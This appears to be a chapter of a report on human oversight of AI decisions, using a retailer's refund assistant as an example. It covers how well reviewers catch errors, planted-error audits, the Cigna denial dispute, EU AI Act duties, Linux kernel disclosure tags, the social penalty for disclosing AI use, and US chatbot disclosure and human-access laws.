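Reviewers can also ignore an AI system. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology. The researchers gave them two exercises, each with 41 student answers already graded by an AI model, and 20 minutes to check the grading of all 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

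Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and then comparing their marks with the AI's. They said afterwards that this was inefficient and that they could not have finished. They preferred to focus on some of the answers, such as those with zero or full marks, or those from students who were failing by a few points. Two groups designed screens with no "accept" button for individual tests, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to regrade each one.

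The workshops collected experiences and design ideas but did not measure how many errors people caught. They suggest that telling reviewers to "oversee" the refund assistant is too vague. Independent judgement protects against automation bias, but if reviewers fully redo every case, the assistant saves the retailer no labour. The retailer can have them redo a sample of cases instead, and has to tell them which cases those are.

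One participant felt bad about taking points away from students. Another had a more positive experience looking for students the AI had wrongly failed. Refund reviewers may have the same preference and search harder for wrong refusals than for wrong payments, so the retailer should measure separately how often they catch each kind of mistake.

### Judges who overrule the machine

Evidence from American courts goes against the idea that people usually defer to machines. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss the first randomised field trial of a risk score in judicial decisions, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges in the treatment group received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, and followed it 70% of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without one.

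Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They also cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which the recommendations' influence declined over time, whereas growing dependence would have increased it.

The trial is good evidence that judges do not simply copy the score, but it doesn't show that they catch its mistakes. If they had followed the good recommendations and rejected the bad ones, their decisions should have been better than the control group's. Another study in the survey found that some of its 62 judges outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed to make good use of information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, which don't predict misconduct particularly well.

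A refund reviewer who checks the records has a better chance of detecting an error than a judge does. The reviewer can look up when a customer's coat arrived, whereas a judge is also predicting what a defendant will do, which no document in the file can confirm.

### How many errors remain after review?

Suppose the assistant makes *E* errors and reviewers, who see every case, catch a share *c* of them. The number of errors left is

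*E* × (1 − *c*)

If reviewers catch 60% of the 180 errors each month, 72 of the 9,000 decisions (0.8%) will still be wrong. If people review only some cases, they can catch only the errors in those cases. In the earlier example of flag-based review, the assistant flagged 900 cases, which contained 90 of the 180 errors.

| Catch rate | Errors left if people review all 9,000 cases | Errors left if people review only the 900 flagged cases |
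|---|---|---|
| 30% | 126 | 153 |
| 60% | 72 | 126 |
| 90% | 18 | 99 |

Hurried review of every case may catch no more errors than careful review of a well-chosen tenth. Reviewers who catch 30% of the errors across all 9,000 cases miss 126 errors, the same number that remain when reviewers check only the flagged cases and catch 60% of the errors there.

Reviewers also reverse decisions that were right. If they do this to a share *f* of the correct decisions, and *N* is the total number of decisions, the errors after review come to

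*E* × (1 − *c*) + (*N* − *E*) × *f*

If reviewers wrongly reverse just 1% of the 8,820 correct decisions, they add about 88 errors to the 72 they missed, for a total of 160. That is only slightly fewer than the 180 the assistant made by itself. If they wrongly reverse more than about 1.2%, review increases the number of errors. The law students' wrongful rejection rates for the date of last payment were far higher, at 24% without the assistant and 13% with it. They were beginners applying a difficult legal requirement, so a trained refund team should do better, but the retailer still needs to check reversals as well as approvals.

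### Measuring the catch rate

The manager can't work out a reviewer's catch rate from how often the reviewer disagrees with the assistant. A reviewer who caught 60% of the assistant's 180 errors and made no mistakes of her own would reverse only 108 of 9,000 decisions, or 1.2%. Another reviewer could reverse the same number and be wrong every time. Green points out that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. The first reviewer would agree with the assistant on 98.8% of decisions, even though she caught most of its errors.

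A manager at a retailer can measure how often reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes by planting cases with known errors among the real ones. She takes errors that the retailer has already confirmed, changes the names and dates, and adds the cases to the normal review queue. The software marks them in a field that reviewers cannot see and blocks any payment or email that would result. At the end of the month, she counts how many the reviewers caught. She should also plant some correct decisions that look suspicious, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them.

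Suppose she plants 50 errors and the reviewers catch 30. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. At those rates, the reviewers would miss between about 50 and 97 of the 180 real errors. With 200 planted errors, the margin would shrink to about seven percentage points either way.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that they can overstate detection, and mentions the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. The radiologists received wrong advice in three in ten cases, whereas the assistant gets one in fifty decisions wrong. If the manager puts 50 planted errors into a single batch of 200 cases, reviewers will become more alert and the result will not reflect how they perform on an ordinary day. Spreading the same 50 over the whole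 month raises the error rate only from 2% to about 2.5%.

Blind second reviews estimate the share of real errors that a reviewer catches. A second person judges a random selection of the cases the first reviewer has already checked, without seeing the assistant's decision or the first reviewer's. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is the share of confirmed errors found by the second reviewer that the first had also caught. In 3,000 cases with 60 errors, the first might catch 36 and the second 42, with 25 caught by both. The estimate is then 25 ÷ 42, or about 60%. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by catching, marking and recatching animals.

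The calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose that 20 of the 60 errors come from a wrong delivery date in the order system, which neither reviewer can detect. Of the other 40, the first reviewer catches 30, the second catches 32, and both catch 24 of the same errors. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is then 24 ÷ 32, or 75%, but the true rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. The estimate is too high because both reviewers relied on the same wrong data. Planted cases can reveal this problem if some contain wrong order data.

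The manager also can't assume the second reviewer is right when the two disagree. Even the trained annotators who prepared the reference answers for the default-judgment study agreed on only 88% to 97% of cases for five of the seven requirements. The researchers collected three judgements per case and used the majority. For refunds, a third person could settle each disagreement by checking the policy and the courier's records.

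A random sample of 150 refund cases contains only about three errors, so second reviews must cover thousands of cases to give a precise catch rate. Planting errors takes less work and can provide a monthly figure. A smaller number of second reviews can then show whether the planted errors resemble the ones reviewers miss.

### Review in name only

Green examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require human discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most research gives no reason to expect people to perform the checks these policies rely on. The policies therefore make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt, and shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the front-line employees who are supposed to correct it.

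The default-judgment results are more encouraging than Green's account, and he himself cites an evaluation that found staff overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, which are harder to check than a payment date in a court file. But his point about legitimacy holds even if reviewers catch a fair number of errors. A retailer that announces "a person checks every refusal" benefits from the claim whether the person catches 90% or 10% of the errors.

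The best-known dispute over nominal review involves the American health insurer Cigna. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx, using internal records reviewed with The Capitol Forum. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of review in total. At that speed, one person could sign off all 9,000 of the refund assistant's decisions in three hours.

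Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In a lawsuit by patients, Cigna's part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give a corrected one. It states that medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

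On 31 March 2025, a federal judge in California denied part of Cigna's request to dismiss the case, letting claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The plaintiffs chose not to. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and the court had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

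Appeals were unlikely to reveal many mistakes. In a document that ProPublica found, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. One patient, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test. He lost his first appeal and won only when an outside doctor read his record, seven months after the test.

Records of what each doctor had on screen, for how long, and how often that doctor rejected a proposed denial would help settle the dispute. But Cigna would have needed test cases with known answers to measure how many wrong denials the doctors could recognise.

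### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For recruitment tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems, the article takes effect on 2 December 2027.

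Under Article 14, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

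For remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's face in camera footage, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

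Faas and colleagues describe a theory by Sterz and colleagues in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge. How the deployer organises her work largely determines whether the overseer is too tired or rushed to check carefully. Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

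The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A retailer with a high-risk recruitment tool could give a trained employee a clear interface and full authority to overrule the tool, and still not know whether she notices when it rejects a qualified applicant. Green proposes that government agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. A company could adopt the evidence requirement by testing whether its reviewers catch planted errors before the recruitment tool handles any real applications.

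## How do staff see what the AI did, and should they say when they used it?

Employees can check an AI system's work only if they know which parts of a case it produced. When they use AI themselves, to write a letter or summarise a file, their colleagues need the same information to check their work. An organisation therefore has to tell staff where AI acts in their work, and staff have to tell managers, colleagues or clients when they have used it. Telling staff is largely a matter of screen design and, for some systems, employment law. Getting staff to tell others is harder, because people who admit to using AI often lose some of their colleagues' respect.

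### Labels on the case screen

Suppose the colleague who answers the coat buyer's call opens her case and reads that the coat came back after 25 days and that wear had torn the lining. The first statement came from a warehouse scanner and the second from the assistant's reading of a photograph, but they look alike on the screen. A source label beside each field shows the colleague where the information came from.

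| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Days since delivery | 25 | Calculated from courier and warehouse records |
| Within the 30-day limit | Yes | Fixed rule |
| Condition of the coat | Lining torn by wear | AI, from the customer's photograph |
| Decision | Refuse | AI, under the returns policy of 1 March |
| Approved by | Nobody | |

He has about a minute, and the labels point him to the photograph because the refusal depends on it and no person has looked at it.

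The check against the 30-day limit and the assessment of the torn lining need different labels, even if one product does both. Software that compares a number of days with 30 will go wrong only if it has a bad date or a bad rule, but a model can misinterpret a photograph even when all its data are right. If the retailer labels both results "automated", the colleague can't tell which came from a calculation and which from a model's judgement.

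Labels on AI-written text are easy to lose. If an employee pastes the assistant's summary into the notes field, it looks like the employee's own note, and the next reader will trust it as if a person had written it. A button that inserts the summary with its label avoids this. When an employee corrects an AI-written field, the label should change to the employee's name, with the AI's original value still available. Otherwise readers can't tell the corrected field from one that nobody has checked.

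The colleague may ignore a label that shows him where to look. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice misled people whichever label it had. A link from the label to the photograph probably helps more than the word "AI".

### Notice to workers under Article 26(7)

The EU's AI Act requires a different kind of disclosure, from employers to staff. Before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they "will be subject to the use of" it (European Union, 2024, Article 26(7)). Like the Act's other rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, this one applies from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Komsitsky, Whinder and Hill Smith, *Workplace AI*, 2026).

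The duty concerns AI that an employer uses on its workers, such as software that evaluates their performance. The refund assistant makes decisions about customers and is probably not high-risk, so the retailer wouldn't have to label the fields on the coat case. The law firm Freshfields finds no such duty for lower-risk systems. But if the retailer used AI to rank its refund staff by how well they handled the assistant's cases, that system could be high-risk, and the staff would be entitled to be told about it.

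The notice can be very general. Article 26(7) does not list what it must contain, so the employer is not expressly required to explain which decisions the system influences or how a worker can correct the system's data. The article also refers to the procedures in existing EU and national law "where applicable", and Freshfields considers it unclear whether the article creates a duty of its own.

Those other laws may require more. The European Commission's *Recital 92*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, leaves in place employers' existing duties to inform or consult workers about decisions to use AI systems, and does not limit those duties to high-risk systems. Member states may also keep or introduce laws more favourable to workers, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A retailer with staff in several EU countries therefore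 can't assume it has no duties to them over its use of AI before December 2027.

### Ways for staff to disclose

Staff can disclose AI use in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to act and how much a reader learns about a particular piece of work.

| Form | Who creates it | What a reader learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statement, such as "our staff may use AI tools" | The organisation, once | That AI might have contributed | It is the same for every document |
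| Label on each document | The employee, every time | Whatever the employee chose to write | It depends on memory and honesty |
| Automatic field in the case record | The software | Which steps involved AI, and when | It misses tools outside the system |
| Tag in a software change | The programmer or the coding tool | That AI contributed to this change | Programmers can leave it out |

Labels that employees write themselves tend to be vague. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a paper on a structured disclosure form for researchers, reports that participants often regarded disclosure as an honour system because nobody could verify it. They were unsure which uses counted, and some asked for a clear threshold. They also worried about how readers would react. One participant would "keep it high level", and another would mention AI only if its contribution was substantial.

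Labelling work as AI-generated can also annoy the person who receives it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as shifting work onto them. Colleagues had sent them output without reviewing or editing it, so they had to verify claims, cut padding or redo the work. One respondent hated being told that a document was AI-generated and needed checking, because the sender had left the checking to the recipient: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

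### One refund letter, two disclosures

Suppose the retailer writes to the coat buyer that the lining tore from wear, which the returns policy doesn't cover. Her case record has a note about the letter that reads "AI was used". That note would be accurate whether an employee wrote the letter and an AI tool checked its spelling, or the assistant wrote the letter and sent it without an employee reading it first.

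The retailer could instead record "AI drafted, employee edited, employee approved".

| Question about the letter | "AI was used" | "AI drafted, employee edited, employee approved" |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first version? | Cannot tell | AI |
| Did a person change it? | Cannot tell | Yes, but not how much |
| Did a person agree to send it? | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Who decided to refuse the refund? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
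| Did anyone check the photograph? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Unlike the bare note, the longer one makes a person answerable for the letter, but it still leaves out the decision, which matters most to the customer. An employee may have carefully edited a letter about a refusal he never questioned. The record therefore needs a separate entry for the decision, such as "AI decided, no review".

If the employee drafts the letter inside the case system, the software can produce these entries automatically. It stores the AI's draft, compares it with the letter that was sent, and records whose account approved the letter. It should keep both versions, since "edited" could mean a new paragraph or a comma. The amount of editing is a poor measure of how carefully someone checked the draft, because an employee who checked every fact and found nothing wrong would leave it unchanged. Rewarding edits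 would also lead staff to make unnecessary ones.

### What happened to the Linux kernel's tags

Contributors to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, send proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who decide whether to accept them. By early 2026 the project's guidance asked anyone who had used an advanced coding tool to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. Leaving it out could "impede the acceptance of your work", according to the guidance as quoted by kernel developer Laurent Pinchart (2026) in a mailing-list reply.

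The project simplified the tag in July. A patch by the maintainer Christian Brauner (2026) replaced the model's name with "LLM" (large language model), because naming products gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. When someone on the mailing list suggested that how far people had relied on AI was more relevant, Brauner replied that the project should drop the general rule and let individual subsystems, the separately maintained parts of the kernel, require attribution as needed. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) reported that a coding agent could easily learn to note what it had done, and gave the example "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

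On 8 October 2026 a meeting of about 30 leading kernel developers agreed to abandon the tag for disclosing AI use, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). In the latest development cycle, 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, others kept quiet, partly because they feared a backlash, and few maintainers were asking about AI use.

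At that level of compliance, a missing tag is only weak evidence that a change was made without AI. If AI had contributed to half of the 18,533 changes, about 9,270 would have needed a tag and about 7,380 of those would have lacked one. Those 7,380 would be 44% of the 16,649 untagged changes, so a maintainer who saw a patch without a tag would only need to lower their estimate of the chance that AI contributed from 50% to 44%.

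By 5 November, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on the tag. An AI agent still may not add a "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, add that line and take full responsibility.

Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should still explain the origin of the content in a cover letter or changelog when a tool created a meaningful amount of a contribution. Minor help such as spelling corrections is exempt. The suggested details are the tools used, the parts affected, the testing and, for short sessions, the prompts. The proposal to drop the tag left these guidelines unchanged, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.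 Reviewers can therefore still use contributors' explanations, although the kernel gave up a uniform label that software could count.

Pinchart objected to removing the tag unless some other form of disclosure was required. He argued that a policy tells people what the project expects and has value even if some ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. His position works better for code than for refund letters. A maintainer can read a patch, run it and question its author, but the coat buyer can't check whether anyone looked at her photograph. The retailer needs a record of who did what even if it doesn't object to the tool.

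### How much does disclosure cost the person who discloses?

Fear of a backlash has some basis. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll ran four experiments with 4,439 participants, publishing their plans before they collected the data. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and motivated, and others did. An earlier poster by Reif and colleagues, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), covers three of the studies. Participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who had other help or none. In a hiring task, participants who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

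In 13 preregistered experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The experiments had more than 3,000 participants, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, the sense that a person is working in a proper and accepted way. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so an employee who says that company policy requires the disclosure is unlikely to avoid the loss.

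*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers rated identical computer code, with descriptions differing only in how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Part of that 9% may be reasonable. The code was the same, but code written with help is weaker evidence of what the engineer can do alone, so a reviewer could lower her estimate of the engineer's ability without being prejudiced against AI. This does not explain why women and older workers lost more. An employer that makes disclosure compulsory could therefore harm some staff more than others, even if the rule is the same for everyone.

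*LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises work by Rae, which found that readers trusted the quality of a text about equally whether or not its label mentioned AI, but thought that creators who had used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. Customers and colleagues might therefore be happy with a refund employee's letters but think less of him for using AI.

These studies mostly measure opinions, but *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) looked at what workers do. It found that workers relied on AI recommendations less, and performed worse, when their use of them was made visible. Workers who acted as evaluators did penalise AI use, and on average they marked a worker down slightly more for adopting three more AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports that people will even accept a loss themselves to punish AI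 users.

Experiments with strangers may exaggerate how large the effect is at work. A manager who has seen an employee handle refunds for three years has much better evidence of his competence than a note saying he used AI. But new employees and job applicants have no such record.

### When the penalty is smaller

Schilke and Reimann's meta-analysis of their experiments found a smaller loss of trust among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, though the loss did not disappear. The hiring result is similar, since the participants who turned AI users down were those who did not use AI themselves. Penalties might therefore shrink as more staff use AI, but the two researchers say in a summary for the University of Arizona it is unclear whether they will.

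People also object to some uses more than others. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett in which people criticised using AI for practical tasks, such as writing code or organising schedules, far less than using it for social ones. When someone uses AI for a social task, others conclude that he cares less about it. An employee who uses AI to find the coat in the order history has little to fear from saying so. But if he used it to write an apology to a customer whose complaint he had mishandled, saying so could spoil the apology.

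It helps to show that a person contributed. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Akpinar et al., 2026) reports how readers rated research abstracts with different disclosures. They rated abstracts written by a person and edited by an AI model highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. When there was no disclosure, readers speculated about where the text had come from, and adding one settled their suspicions and made them trust the text more.

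This last result conflicts with Schilke and Reimann's finding of a penalty even when people already suspected AI use. One study measured trust in a text and the other trust in a person, which may explain some of the conflict. For the retailer, this favours a note saying that the employee edited and approved the text over one that only mentions AI.

More detail about AI use may reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* compared news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, but both kinds led readers to check sources more often, which is a benefit for the retailer. The study had 40 participants, too few to settle the matter, and a colleague who has to act on a case needs more information than a newspaper reader. Even so, the result suggests showing one line on the screen and putting the drafts and timestamps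 behind a link.

Disclosing AI use may also keep colleagues talking to each other. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), people who read scenarios in which workers used AI for a task were less inclined to ask colleagues for help afterwards. The decline varied between tasks, and making AI use visible may have limited it. The experiment measured intentions in imagined situations, so it is weak evidence at most.

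### Concealment and late disclosure

In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own. Shame is one reason. A respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", while another would disclose AI use to avoid "taking way more credit than I deserve". Others don't think their use is worth mentioning. A survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, cited in *Expectations and Practices*, found that people failed to disclose AI use partly because they had decided for themselves that it was appropriate, or because AI had become normal.

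Hiding carries its own risk. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust when a third party exposes their AI use than when they disclose it. But that is a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose that disclosure costs an employee an amount of trust *d*, exposure costs him *e*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. Hiding then costs him *q* × *e* on average, which is less than *d* whenever

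*q* < *d* / *e*

If being caught hiding AI use hurts someone's reputation twice as much as disclosing it, an employee who cares only about his reputation is better off hiding it unless the chance of being caught is above one half. For an ordinary refund letter, that chance is probably far lower.

A firm can lose much more when its undisclosed use of AI is exposed. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the Australian government's employment department on the computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. A corrected version in October removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed for the first time that the team had used a generative AI model. Deloitte agreed to repay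 the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the report's recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte repaid money for a faulty report that included fake references. Disclosing the use of AI in the first version would have given the department a reason to look them up before publication, which takes a few hours and no special expertise. By October, the firm was disclosing its use of AI alongside a list of the report's errors, so readers had good reason to connect the two. A note that AI had drafted certain sections and that a named employee had checked every citation would have been more useful than disclosure alone, because someone would have had to check the citations before signing the note.

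### Does a duty to disclose drive AI use underground?

Torvalds worried that a mandatory tag might scare people away from AI tools, and he thought many were ashamed to admit using them. The kernel's figures show that an unenforced rule produces poor data, but not that it increased concealment, since there were no tags before the rule and much of the non-disclosure came from people who had never read it. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, told the October meeting that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it.

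Automatic recording is a third possibility. If the case system records that AI drafted the coat letter, the employee doesn't have to disclose it and can't leave it out. In the formula above, *q* is close to 1 for any tool connected to the system. The note also appears in the same form on every colleague's cases, so it no longer singles out those who are honest about using AI. This may also reduce suspicion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes research in which trust penalties arose in mixed settings, where people believed that only some of the content came from AI.

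The employee can still avoid the tool, however. *Barriers to AI Adoption* is the best evidence against simply making everything visible, because observed workers gave up useful help and did worse. A strict recording rule could also lead an employee to copy the customer's message into a chatbot on his own phone. The retailer would then have no record of the AI's contribution, and the customer's details would be in a system the retailer does not control.

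Someone handling the coat case needs to know that AI drafted the letter. Using the record to rank employees by how much AI they use is unnecessary, would make staff afraid of the record, and could amount to surveillance. The retailer can show the entry within each case, keep individual employees' totals out of performance reviews, and tell staff so before it starts recording. It also needs to make the approved tool at least as convenient as the one on the employee's phone.

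For work outside the case system, such as a report for a client, the retailer still has to rely on staff to say how they used AI. It can ask for a short statement of what AI did and what a named person checked, and exempt spelling corrections and similar help, as the kernel's guidelines do. A manager who wants honest answers could start by adding that statement to her own reports.

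## What must customers be told, and when are they owed a person?

The coat buyer never sees the case screen or its source labels. She depends on the retailer to tell her that an AI system refused her refund and to give her a way to reach a person. Companies used to decide largely for themselves whether to do either. Several jurisdictions now regulate what companies must tell customers about AI, and a few have begun to regulate access to staff as well.

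| Rule | When it applies | What the company must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI disclosure law | A customer clearly asks whether she is dealing with AI | Tell her | The state's consumer protection division |
| Maine's chatbot law | A reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a person | Tell her clearly that it is not human | The state, under its unfair trade practices law |
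| California's AB 1609, from 1 January 2027 | The company has more than $500 million in national revenue and customers in California | Disclose the AI if a reasonable person is likely to be misled, and offer a route to a person within time limits | Public prosecutors |
| New York City's proposed rule | A business serving New Yorkers uses any automated customer service system | Disclose it at the start, offer a one-step transfer or a fallback, and keep records for three years | The city's consumer agency |
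| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system deals directly with people, and this is not obvious | Design the system so that people know | National authorities |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | A company sells financial services at a distance through online tools | Provide a person on request before the contract, and in justified cases afterwards | National authorities |

### Telling the customer that she is dealing with AI

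Suppose the refund assistant chats with customers under the name Sophie, beside a photograph of a woman. Under Utah's general rule, the retailer must disclose that Sophie is an AI system only if a customer clearly asks. This spares customers who don't care from reading a notice, but it doesn't help those who believe the photograph, because they have no reason to ask.

Maine's law requires a business to give clear notice, even if the customer doesn't ask, when its chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking she is dealing with a human being. If its chatbot used that name and photograph, the retailer would have to give the notice to everyone who opened the chat.

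California chose a similar test. AB 1609, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), bars large companies from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. They must also disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is "likely to be misled". A June draft, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), required disclosure only if such a person "would be misled", so prosecutors now have slightly less to prove. The disclosure must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a telephone assistant must speak it, and a line in the website's terms and conditions would not be enough.

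By contrast, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act makes disclosure the default, with an exception where the use of AI would be obvious, in the circumstances, to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Customers must be told by the time of their first interaction, so the retailer can't wait until the end of the chat.

If the retailer renamed Sophie "RefundBot" and replaced the photograph with a drawing of a robot, it might not need a further notice in Maine, California or the EU. It would still need one under New York City's proposed rule, which requires disclosure at the outset whatever the system looks like. A first line such as "You are chatting with an automated assistant" is easy to add and should satisfy all five rules, provided the assistant answers truthfully when a customer asks.

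All five rules concern the system the customer is talking to, which may not be the system that decided her case. If the coat buyer phones and an employee reads her the assistant's refusal, none of these rules requires him to mention the AI, because she is talking to a person. His screen would show the entry "AI decided, no review", but he could end the call without telling her.

### The route to a person under AB 1609

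AB 1609 covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, wherever they are based, when they serve customers whose account address is in California. The invented retailer is probably too small. If the average refund request is for $100 and requests total a tenth of sales, 10,000 requests a month imply sales of about $120 million a year. But suppose it has grown past the threshold.

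The retailer would have to give customers a simple way to ask for a person during its regular business hours, on every platform where it provides customer service. A menu option or a commonly understood command, such as typing "agent", would be enough. The retailer would then have to make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment, within one business day of her request, for a person to contact her. The retailer could choose either option, so the coat buyer couldn't insist on the 15 minutes. Pharmacies could also comply by returning a call within one business hour.

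The law also limits waiting after she reaches someone. The retailer must make a good-faith effort to keep each hold to 15 minutes and her total time in holds and escalation queues to one hour.

"Good faith" has a fairly lenient definition. A company meets the standard if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable methods designed to achieve compliance, so one customer who waits 25 minutes does not prove a violation. A prosecutor would have to look at how the company planned for such requests and how often it missed the limits. AB 1609 doesn't require companies to record how often they miss the limits, but a company without those records would struggle to show that its methods were reasonable. The National Law Review advises retailers to check that their chatbot suppliers and call centres can track hold times and log transfers.

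The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. If the coat buyer asks for a person by replying to her refusal email, the 15 minutes don't start, but they do if she asks in the chat. She has no way of knowing this unless it's in the email.

Other exceptions are for particular industries and circumstances:

- hospitals, when they communicate about care, appointments or billing;
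- consumer reporting agencies, which compile credit reports;
- telecommunications and water services that comply with certain state utility rules;
- lines reserved for employees or other businesses; and
- failures caused by emergencies, outages or unforeseen events beyond the company's control.

The definition of "services" also excludes services that have a free option. A company that had no telephone support on 1 January 2027 does not have to add it, as long as customers can promptly reach a person another way.

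The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only a public prosecutor can bring a case under the act itself. The National Law Review warns that customers might still base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on an alleged violation.

The bill was originally stricter. In January, Assemblymember Zbur's office (2026) announced a five-minute limit for both chat and telephone, with no mention of appointments. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that legislators also removed a requirement to have a complaints process for customers who could not get help from a person. This was a loss for visibility, because managers could have used those complaints to find where customers were unable to reach a person.

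### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026 New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that is broader than California's and under which good intentions would count for less. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that it would apply to any company doing business in the city and to any system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating. This includes old-fashioned telephone menus. Unlike California's rule, the proposal has no revenue threshold, so the invented retailer would have to comply if it had customers in the city.

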